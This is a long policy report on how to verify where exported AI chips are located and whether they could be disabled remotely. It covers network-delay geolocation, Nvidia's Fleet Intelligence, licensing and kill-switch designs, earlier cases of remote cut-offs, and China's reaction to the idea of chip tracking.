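Suppose a landmark in Singapore measures how long a chip takes to reply, and the chip should be in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water. A 10-millisecond reply rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. But even a 1-millisecond reply only places the chip within 100 km, an area that includes Singapore, part of Johor and some Indonesian islands, so one landmark can't show which of the three countries the chip is in.

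More landmarks narrow the area because the chip has to be inside every landmark's circle. Suppose two landmarks are 1,600 km apart and each gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. Each circle covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, but on a flat map the two overlap in about 330,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Malaysia. A third landmark off to one side could shrink the overlap further.

Landmarks can also produce a tighter estimate than the physical limit gives by timing signals to one another over known distances. They then convert the chip's delay into a distance using a curve that about 95 percent of those measurements fall under. The resulting area is smaller, but it is a statistical estimate and will sometimes be wrong. To avoid accusing an honest owner, the plan is to flag a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days.

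The plan cites 2022 research by Kohls and Diaz that located machines with a median error under 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe. Researchers achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. This is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but barely enough to distinguish Taiwan from mainland China, since the strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. The plan calls for especially dense landmarks there. The method cannot identify a street address, so if a licence allowed chips in one building in Kuala Lumpur, it could not detect that the operator had moved them across town.

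### The H100 prototype and the cost

A rudimentary version of chip location verification has already worked on Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used Google cloud servers. A landmark network may therefore not need new buildings or equipment. Neither account gives the prototype's accuracy, and the demonstration was a mild test because the people running it wanted it to succeed. But it is good evidence that chips already in customers' data centres have the necessary hardware.

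If so, Nvidia would mainly have to write and distribute new firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer who now works on chip security, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think this would be much work. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that development would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each.

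Even the higher figure would buy only about 45 eight-chip AI servers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If that is even roughly right, two years of landmark servers at the highest price would have cost about $56 per smuggled chip, while each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. These figures don't include the owners' work on their networks or official investigations of suspicious readings. The investigations could easily cost more than the landmark servers.

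### How other checks compare

In September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET published a comparison of ways to verify a chip's location. They found that network signals were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Site inspections and sworn statements from companies, the alternatives in the Chip Security Act, require human work every time. The magazine also considered signals the hardest to evade.

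Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based verification and on-site inspections equally high for effectiveness, but inspections require far more labour. They would have inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering. Inspectors should also check the identity of whoever shows them around. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm.

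Live video costs less than a visit, but a smuggler could use AI to generate a convincing picture of a full server room. An inspector can make that harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald still rate video as only moderately effective.

The paper's oddest suggestion, which may be one of its best, is for BIS to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. If the hypothetical operator had secretly sent 1,500 of its 8,000 chips to China, a request for 20 chips would include at least one of the missing ones about 98 percent of the time. The operator would then have to explain why it couldn't deliver. However, BIS would first need a reliable list of who owns which chip, and embassy staff would have to learn to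 recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia already receives readings from some customers' chips through Fleet Intelligence. It announced the tool in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves to catch overheating, faults and wasted power. It said then that its chips had no hardware tracking technology.

The service became generally available in May 2026, at no charge. According to Nvidia's technical description, customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the chips' power use, temperature, workload and errors, along with the state of the network connections, and sends these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent can't change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it sends.

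The service also checks whether each chip is genuine, once a day or on request. The chip signs measurements of its own configuration, and Nvidia compares them with the values it expects. This attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Hopper chips, which include the H100, can send readings but can't prove their identity through the service. The H100 demonstration suggests that Nvidia could extend attestation to Hopper chips.

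The location information may be much weaker than the identity check. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a new machine first appears without a location. The customer then assigns it to a "compute zone", which might be a data centre, a state or a country. A zone entered this way shows only where the customer says the machine is.

Nvidia seems to be developing, or already using, a better way to locate chips. Avellar and Grunewald say the company has confirmed that it is working on location verification based on network delays, using its own servers, and that this will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes the tool as already estimating locations this way. According to Infobae, Nvidia also told Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in. These reports don't establish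 whether BIS would receive measured locations or the customer's own labels, and the data's value depends largely on which it receives.

Even a basic reading can help locate a chip, because it usually arrives from an internet address. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips on monitoring pages whose addresses seemed to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). They included 32 B300s, which companies need a US licence to send there. The pages came from another Nvidia monitoring tool, and anyone could read the chips' unique identifiers without a password. Lava warned that an internet address does not prove location, because an owner can route traffic through another country. It also said its finding did not establish a violation. But Nvidia could perhaps use the identifiers to find out from its own records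 who first bought the chips, which would be a useful start for an investigator.

The readings go to Nvidia's own servers, so the company could hand them over if the government subpoenaed them. According to Nvidia's guide, the company keeps them for 365 days by default, though the customer can change that period. If the subpoena came in December 2026, Nvidia might have no readings from before December 2025. The location data might also be incomplete, even for enrolled chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, perhaps because some customers never fill in a zone.

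### The November 2026 requirement

In early November 2026, Nvidia began making the tool compulsory for computing companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia cloud partners, according to Tom's Hardware. It remained optional for other customers. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips.

The broader requirement for foreign neoclouds followed on 30 November. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* describes it as covering AI cloud providers outside the country generally, while CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says it covers only "some" of them. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

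This is a company's condition for its customers, not a government regulation. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and didn't explain exactly how the audits would check a chip's location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia hadn't disclosed any penalties for refusing. Nvidia could presumably stop selling to a neocloud that refused, which would be a serious threat to a company that depends on getting the newest chips.

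Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time. In October a spokesperson had told Tom's Hardware that tens of millions of Nvidia chips were in service in approved countries. On those figures the tool covered well under 1 percent of the chips in service, although the larger number may include chips in gaming computers. The requirement would raise the share, but it doesn't apply to a foreign bank or university that runs its own servers, or to a distributor with chips in a warehouse.

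### Whether companies can track chips at scale

Congressman Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives privately reacting along the lines of "yes, of course we can do it", Infobae reports, but acknowledged that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia didn't confirm his account, and Foster has an interest in repeating it because he sponsors the Chip Security Act. But the account fits with what AI Frontiers reports, that Nvidia had already acknowledged by May 2025 that sending limited data about a chip's location was technically feasible.

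In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other industry groups asked for a full feasibility study before Congress legislated. The association was still publicly expressing doubts in March 2026.

The association's doubts may have been about a harder problem. Some of the many chip companies it represents may not build a suitable key into their products. Google already tracks its own AI chips for security, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*, but Google controls the data centres and has no reason to deceive itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats protection against physical tampering as an open research problem, especially if the attacker is a government.

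So Foster's account and the association's objection could both be largely right. Nvidia can probably locate most of the chips that cooperating customers are running, but nobody has publicly shown that the same system works across millions of chips when some owners are trying to defeat it.

### Chips that don't answer

Remote checks miss chips that are switched off, in boxes, in transit or disconnected from the internet. Some owners keep their most sensitive computers offline for legitimate security reasons. Smugglers usually move chips before anyone installs them, so delay-based verification can miss the diversion as it happens and could detect the chip later only if the new owner connects it.

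The readings can also be false. An owner might delay a chip's replies, but that would mostly widen the area where the chip could be and might look suspicious. Making a chip appear closer than it is would be much harder, though Avellar and Grunewald don't consider it impossible. Someone with physical access might also extract the secret key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small hardware differences instead. Their method recognised up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but it would need much larger tests before an exporter could rely on it.

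Missing readings are still useful if the exporter knows how many to expect. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, about three of the operator's 8,000 chips would fail in a typical month. If 1,500 stopped reporting in the same week, hardware faults would not plausibly explain it. A power cut or network problem might explain it, but should end within days.

### What a demand would yield

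If BIS demanded all of a hypothetical exporter's records on the operator's 8,000 chips, some would be much stronger evidence than others.

| Data | Which chips it covers | What it shows | How recent it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping papers | All 8,000, but 3,000 only as far as the distributor | Where the exporter delivered them | The day of delivery |
| Repair logs | About 36 a year | Where the customer wanted a replacement sent | The date of the repair |
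| Monitoring readings | The 2,000 on the monitoring service | Which chips are running, and perhaps the location the customer gave | Minutes to a day old |
| Delay-based verification | Those running, connected and able to attest | A country or region | Minutes to days old |
| Site inspection | Those the inspector can see and test | Which building they are in | The day of the visit |

The exporter could already produce the data in the first three rows. The last two would require it to do something new, which BIS would find harder to compel without a licence condition or the Chip Security Act.

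Comparing the records would show more than reading any of them alone. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg made a similar comparison for Megaspeed, and its reporting suggested that the company's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported from Nvidia. Huang disputes this, and neither side has published a list of serial numbers that would settle the question.

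Suppose the hypothetical exporter imposed a requirement like Nvidia's and the operator had to enrol every chip. The exporter would expect readings from 8,000 chips but receive them from only 6,500, because the operator had secretly sent the rest to China. If its distributor had kept track of the serial numbers, the exporter could compare the readings with the sales records and identify the 1,500 chips that had never sent one. The operator might say they were still in boxes. The exporter could give it a week to switch them on, or send someone to open the boxes. If the chips didn't appear, BIS would know which serial numbers to look for and whom to question, but not where in China the chips were.

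## Whether AI chips can be disabled remotely

If BIS learned the serial numbers of 1,500 chips that had gone to China, it might next want the exporter to switch them off. The exporter probably couldn't do that today. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement NVIDIA published in August 2025, denies that the company's GPUs (graphics processing units, which include its AI chips) have any kill switch or backdoor (a hidden way in). NVIDIA has a commercial reason to deny it, since it would lose customers who suspected otherwise. But many governments and rivals would like to find a hidden switch in these chips, and nobody has publicly shown one.

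The denial does not rule out a disabling update. Nvidia signs the firmware that its recent AI chips check before they start, so it could in principle write a version that stopped them from working. But the owner would have to install it. A bank that applies every update promptly might do so, but a smuggler would keep the old version.

### What a seller can withdraw today

An exporter that can't disable a chip remotely can still stop supporting the chip's owner. The effect depends on what the data centre gets from the exporter day to day.

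An exporter can do harm most quickly by withdrawing a service it runs itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed controls, rates cutting off a cloud customer as already deployable because cloud companies do it routinely. The same applies to a data centre that owns its chips but relies on the exporter's online software to assign work to them. New jobs could stop within hours, although competent staff could probably install replacement software within days or weeks. Losing Fleet Intelligence would do much less damage, since it only monitors the chips.

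Nvidia already sells licensed software that divides one chip among several virtual machines (separate simulated computers). According to Nvidia's documentation, a virtual machine without a licence slows down about 20 minutes after starting and again after 24 hours. But customers can keep the server that issues licences in their own building, and they can use the whole chip without this software.

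Drivers, the programs through which a computer operates its chips, keep working when updates end. A data centre cut off from updates would gradually accumulate security flaws that it couldn't fix, and after a year or more it might struggle to run new AI software. But it could get copies of newer drivers from someone else.

Withdrawing repairs would disable chips even more slowly. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate, the hypothetical Malaysian operator would lose only about 36 of its 8,000 chips a year. But when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, a rate that would give the operator about 725 faults a year. Even if every fault destroyed a chip, which is very unlikely, more than 90 percent of the chips would still work a year later.

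| What the exporter withdraws | When a running data centre would suffer | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Online software that assigns work | Within hours | Install its own |
| Licences for dividing chips | Minutes to a day after a restart, or when the current licence ends | Use whole chips |
| Monitoring | Little direct harm | Use another tool |
| Drivers and security updates | Usually after months | Keep old versions or get copies elsewhere |
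| Repairs and spare parts | Over months or years | Take parts from idle servers |

These times are rough estimates, and a poorly run site would have problems sooner. But a ban on support would do little to help a government that wanted chips to stop working in the first week of a war.

### Licences that run out

The best-developed proposal is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has an unused digital licence. This licence is a small signed file, unrelated to the export licence that BIS gives a seller. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that would need only new firmware. It would work as follows:

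1. The owner sends a regulator the chips' identity numbers.
2. The regulator signs a licence for each chip, stating how many clock cycles (the basic ticks of a processor) it may run.
3. The chip checks the signature, the identity number and a serial number that shows whether it has used the licence before.
4. The chip permanently records the licence as used and starts counting down.
5. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts until it has another licence.

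Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.8 billion cycles a second would use that up in about 6.4 days:

10^15 ÷ (1.8 × 10^9) ≈ 556,000 seconds

The regulator would hold the key that signs licences, and the chip would need only the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't make one. Petrie thinks the chip maker shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because it might avoid refusing one when that would make it look bad. But the maker would still hold the key that signs firmware, and anyone who stole that key could sign firmware with no licence check.

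Offline licensing also works for chips with an internet connection. If a data centre is disconnected, its owner can request licences by email from another computer and carry the files in. The regulator wouldn't need remote access to the chips.

The permanent memory that records used licences could limit how quickly the system would disable chips. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits available. If 100 licences had to last five years, each would have to cover about 18 days of constant use. If the regulator stopped issuing licences on the first day of a war and renewal dates were evenly spread, half the chips would still be running nine days later. Owners who had stockpiled licences would keep their chips running longer. The regulator could make hoarding harder by demanding proof that each chip had used its previous licence before issuing another.

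A firmware update could add remote disabling to chips that companies have already sold. The H100 appears to have the necessary security features, based on Nvidia's product description, which doesn't give the amount of free secure memory. Petrie suggests using regulation to make owners install the update or, failing that, making it a condition of their warranty or future purchases. Neither approach would do much about chips that smugglers already have.

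In 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and could deploy it within a year. No major chip maker has announced such a system since. This may reflect a lack of incentive rather than ability, since no law requires such a system and Nvidia opposes the idea.

Petrie also expected licensing to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some gaming cards in 2021, because a licensing system doesn't need to recognise what a chip is computing. But those limits also show how software controls can fail. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one card, and by 2022 miners had software that bypassed it entirely. An AI chip's firmware would probably be better protected, but its owner could also have much more to gain from breaking it.

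### Chips that can't start without permission

Under a stricter design, each time a chip powered on, it would be unable to compute until someone authorised it again. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building this into the circuits, using thousands of small "security blocks" that would each control an essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

Every block would start with an allowance of zero. It would generate a random number, which the owner would send to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser would sign a licence for that number and return it. The block would check the signature, add to its allowance and let its part of the chip work until the allowance ran out. Because the number is new each time, an owner couldn't stockpile licences for future restarts.

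Petrie chose a dead man's switch, which stops a chip unless someone keeps renewing its licence, because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection. A smuggler could block an "off" command by cutting the connection, but the chip would then stop when its licence ran out.

An honest operator without a network connection could still use the chips by carrying the licence renewal data on a USB stick. Each renewal would take about 10 kilobytes per chip, or roughly 80 megabytes for the Malaysian operator's 8,000 chips. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't immediately stop the chips. But every restart would require another exchange, and a secret military site might not want to let even that little data out.

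The authoriser would keep the private signing key off the chip, and the blocks would contain only the public key. An attacker who took the chip apart wouldn't find a secret key to copy, so the main design is safer than location checks in that respect. The attacker would instead have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

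The paper proposes a design and reports no results from a working chip. The design is aimed mainly at a secret project with about $1 billion to spend, and the paper treats an attack by a government as a harder case. That harder case would apply if chips reached the Chinese state.

Nobody could add these blocks to an existing chip. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. A project that started in January 2027 might therefore produce chips between mid-2028 and 2031, but they wouldn't be common until 2032 to 2035. AI may have shortened the design work since the estimate was made, but it can't do as much to shorten the time that customers keep their old chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly points out that older chips would run for years with few or no built-in controls of any kind.

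A separate security device might reach existing chips sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could design and test one type in under two years, then attach it to chips already in use. It would put a secure processor beside the AI chip, perhaps in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Someone would have to install it at each server, so it could work for a cooperative data centre but not for chips whose location is unknown.

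Parts of these designs are already used in commercial products. Many computers won't start with unsigned firmware, and O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which sold customers licences to unlock processor features. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that some companies' licences already let them deactivate chip features remotely. It also warns that commercial systems generally don't have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

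### Foster's licensing bill

Congressman Foster plans to propose a law in 2027. According to Infobae, it would require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act would only help officials find a diverted chip.

Foster has long wanted to stop unlicensed chips from booting. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) describes his plan to do this and to track chips. The boot restriction was the more complex part, and the Chip Security Act does not include it.

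Foster has not published the new bill. Its most important details will be who issues the licences, whether chips in the United States need them too, and what happens to chips already sold. A clear duty to build the function would remove much of the doubt about whether officials can require it under existing law, but it wouldn't speed up the engineering. If Congress passed the bill at the end of 2027, firmware might be ready a year later on Petrie's estimate, and the more secure hardware between late 2029 and late 2031.

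### Limits that depend on location

A regulator could also make a chip's licence depend on the chip's location. The issuer would sign the next licence only if a location check showed that the chip was near enough to an approved place. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and proposes that governments require new chips to prove their location in order to function at all.

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* offers draft wording for a rule. In countries where Burga suspects smuggling, a company could import the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without an export licence, or about 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. Location checks could qualify from 60 days after publication, and functions that sharply slowed a diverted chip, perhaps by revoking its operating licence, could qualify from ten months. Exporters could choose between the two, so many would presumably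 offer only location checks, which are easier. Burga based the proposal on an export exception that BIS said in May 2025 it would withdraw, though BIS could attach the same incentive to another rule.

Slowing a chip is less drastic than stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which an unlicensed chip would run at 1 percent of its normal performance, so 8,000 chips would do the work of 80. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown would also interrupt harmless work on the same system, and proposes adjustable limits instead. A regulator could use these to try to prevent someone from training a large model while still allowing smaller jobs.

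Location-dependent limits are much harder to enforce on disconnected chips than ordinary licences are. A chip in a sealed laboratory can't respond to a timing signal, so the regulator would have to disable it or rely on an inspector to confirm its location. If the inspector's approval lasted a month, someone could move the chip the next day and use it elsewhere for the rest of the month.

Mistakes also matter more if a failed location check automatically limits the chip. When a slow network makes a chip look too far away, an owner can explain this to an exporter who asks, but an automatic limit would stop a customer's work. The regulator would need to allow several days for repeat checks, and smuggled chips would also run during those days. Near the Taiwan Strait, where timing can barely distinguish chips on one side from chips on the other, an automatic limit could easily stop the wrong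 chips.

| Design | Who signs | Disconnected chips | Chips already sold | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable licences in firmware | Regulator; the maker signs the firmware | Work with licences carried in by hand | Possible if the owner updates | About a year after work begins |
| Blocks that need permission at every start | An authoriser, or several together | Work, but every restart needs an exchange | No | 18 months to four years |
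| Location-dependent licences | Probably BIS or the exporter | Stop, or rely on inspections | Possible for some, if the owner updates | Ten months in Burga's draft; longer for secure hardware |

### One key for hospitals and allies

Nvidia's main objection is that any kill switch creates a single point of failure. It says the systems that use its GPUs include medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. A licensing law could exempt the chips inside a scanner, but a hospital might still send its images to a data centre that runs on H100s the law does cover. A mistake could also cause damage without any attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines.

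Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for officials. This example only partly supports Nvidia's objection, because the flaw that researcher Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994 let users defeat the official access and still encrypt their messages. The equivalent failure for AI chips would be a smuggler evading the control, rather than a hacker disabling the chips a hospital relies on.

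The harm a stolen key could do depends on the chip's design. A thief with the key can shut down a chip that obeys a signed "off" command. If the chip instead needs a signed licence to keep running, the thief can only keep chips running that should have stopped. To shut down such chips in a hospital, an attacker would have to destroy the signing keys, block the licensing service until the current licences expire, or find a flaw in the chips themselves. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes keeping backup keys in different places and using separate keys for different batches of chips, which would limit some of this damage.

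None of that protects an ally from the legitimate key holder. If the US government alone signed the licences, it could stop a German or Japanese data centre during a trade dispute by letting its licences lapse. Ansari considers this political problem the main objection to remote disabling.

The usual response is to split the power to sign licences among several parties. If there are n key holders and a licence needs k signatures, a thief must steal k keys to forge one, and n − k + 1 holders must refuse to sign before the chips stop. For example, if three governments hold keys and a licence needs two signatures, a thief must steal two keys, and two governments must refuse to sign to stop the chips. Requiring all three signatures would make forging a licence harder, but it would also let any one government stop every chip.

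This protects allies by preventing any one government from acting alone, which may be what a government wants most in wartime. The United States could require its own signature on every licence, but then its allies would be no safer than before. Nobody seems to have worked out in detail who would hold the keys, or what would happen if two holders were at war. Giving hospitals long licences would be an easier fix, but it would also give smugglers a strong reason to pose as hospitals.

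### Harvesters from Melitopol

Suppliers have remotely disabled other exported products during conflicts. The best-known case involves farm machines. In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 machines from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership. In May, CNN reported that the machines were worth nearly $5 million and that some had been taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The thieves could not use the combine harvesters because they had been locked remotely.

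It isn't clear whether the dealer or the manufacturer locked the machines. CNN relied heavily on an anonymous local businessman, so the theft and the lock are plausible but not thoroughly documented. Nobody reported a government order. The dealer was the victim of the theft and presumably wanted the machines locked, so locking them avoided most of the legal trouble an AI chip exporter would face. The businessman also said the thieves had found people in Russia to try to bypass the lock, and that the thieves could still sell the parts.

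### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became essential to Ukraine's army in 2022. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson then corrected the account. Coverage there was already off, and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on. Musk said he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, and later added that US sanctions on Crimea also required government permission. The refusal is well established, but it didn't disable any working service.

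Reuters reported a more serious allegation in July 2025, that Musk had ordered a shutdown in Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake the region. The order reportedly cut off at least 100 terminals, so Ukrainian drones lost their connection and artillery units had trouble aiming. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate. No known law or government order required the shutdown.

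In February 2026 SpaceX began blocking terminals in Ukraine that weren't on an approved list. Ukraine's defence ministry had asked for help because Russian troops were using smuggled terminals. Ukrainian officials and Musk both said the measure was working, although some Ukrainian users who hadn't registered reportedly lost service too. Of these cases, this one is the most like a licensing system for chips, because the supplier stopped trying to identify every smuggled device and instead required honest users to identify theirs.

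### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's state oil company Rosneft holds about 49 percent. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara. The company lost access to its email, Teams messaging and some of its data, though it said it had fully paid for its licences.

Microsoft itself decided to suspend services to Nayara, apparently because of how it interpreted the EU sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled. This is the best documented of the cut-offs because of the court case, though Microsoft never fully explained its legal reasoning. The refinery kept running throughout, but at a reduced rate, which reports linked to trouble with shipping and buyers.

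### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC uses many of them in Taiwan. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that both companies could disable the machines if China invaded, and that ASML could do so remotely. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, US officials had raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines off.

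The companies declined to comment. Nobody has used the remote-disabling function in a conflict, so it is unclear whether it would work after an invader had cut the factory's connections. The report did not identify a law that would let a government order its use. Even if nobody used it, the machines might soon stop running. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers for materials, parts and software.

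### How an AI chip differs

A Starlink terminal is useless without SpaceX's network, and Nayara's email ran on Microsoft's computers, so each supplier could stop the customer by withdrawing something it still provided. An AI chip rented from an American cloud company is just as easy to cut off. But a chip in the customer's own building needs only electricity, cooling and software that is already there. A ban on maintenance would barely affect a data centre, though it might soon stop a chip factory, whose machines need regular attention from ASML's engineers.

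The harvesters are more like AI chips, because they could work without the seller until someone locked them. But they already had a built-in radio link and a locking function when they were stolen, while Nvidia says its chips have no such function. A data centre's owner can also block any outside connection.

Remote disabling could also stop an invader from using captured chips, as the examples of the harvesters and the machines in Taiwan suggest. This would be easier than disabling chips to punish a customer, and the owner might want it. A Taiwanese data centre could choose chips with renewable licences and ask the issuer to stop renewing them after an attack. Nvidia might object less to this arrangement, because its statement distinguishes a hardwired kill switch from optional software that the user controls, such as the remote-wipe feature on a phone. The owner's consent would also remove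 most of the legal risk of sending the order.

The hypothetical Malaysian operator wouldn't consent to disabling the 1,500 chips it secretly sent to China. Its Chinese buyer wouldn't install new firmware and could keep the chips off the internet. The exporter could disable those chips only if it had sold them with a licensing system already running and the buyer had failed to break it.

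## How foreign buyers and exporters have responded

Chinese officials have given the possibility of a kill switch in Nvidia's AI chips as a reason not to buy them, though nobody has publicly demonstrated one. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20 chip and told it to submit documents explaining them, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025).

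The regulator said it was suspicious because US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Lawmakers had called for tracking, but in a bill that is still not law. The claim about the experts may be a distorted version of research suggesting that engineers could add such functions to existing chips. The regulator published no test results, and no technical findings from its inquiry had come to light by 5 December 2026. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors (Fortune, 2025) and published its longer statement against kill switches within days.

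### China's guidance against buying

In August 2025 Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work. Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Trung Quốc tẩy chay chip Nvidia và AMD*, a Vietnamese account of Bloomberg's reporting, says the guidance also covered AMD's chips, which the regulator's summons had not mentioned. According to Bloomberg, officials asked buyers in some letters why they hadn't chosen Chinese chips and whether they had found security problems in Nvidia's.

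The *Financial Times* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had offended Chinese leaders by saying the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology.

Nvidia reportedly stopped making the H20 that month. According to the *Financial Times*, the regulator told large technology companies in September to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China. Reuters reported in November that China had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones.

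The H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, got a similar reception. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. About a month later, the Chinese government told technology companies to pause their orders while it considered requiring H200 buyers to purchase a set share of Chinese chips as well, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*.

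### What the sales figures can show

China and Hong Kong provided 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2021 but only 13 percent in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025). Sales there rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion, but their share of revenue fell because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew much faster. These figures predate the summons, so they don't measure its effect.

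The later figures are more useful, because the US government was allowing some sales and China was discouraging them.

| Period | US policy | Chinese policy | Nvidia's AI chip sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | Allowed the H20 | Urged companies to avoid it | About $50 million of H20s |
| February to April 2026 | Licensed the H200 | Held up purchases | No H200s |
| May to July 2026 | Licensed the H200 | Let in a small number | H200s worth under 1% of data-centre revenue |
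| August to October 2026 | Licensed the H200 | Let several companies have about 10,000 each | $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips |

Nvidia had expected to sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the first of these periods if restrictions eased, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). It sold about $50 million. This was partly because the US government had not published a regulation setting out Nvidia's promised 15 percent payment. But China's guidance probably caused most of the shortfall, because a company with a US licence still needed a willing buyer.

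The US government approved nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. But in November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were still waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

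China's reasons for holding up the H200 purchases are less clear. UDN's *輝達重返大陸AI晶片市場 賣出頭一批H200占資料中心營收不到1%* reports that Trump, after visiting Beijing in May, said President Xi had withheld approval because he wanted to develop China's own chipmakers. Trump is not a neutral source on Xi's motives, but the proposed quota supports his account, because requiring a company to buy Chinese chips alongside its H200s would not stop anyone from disabling the H200s.

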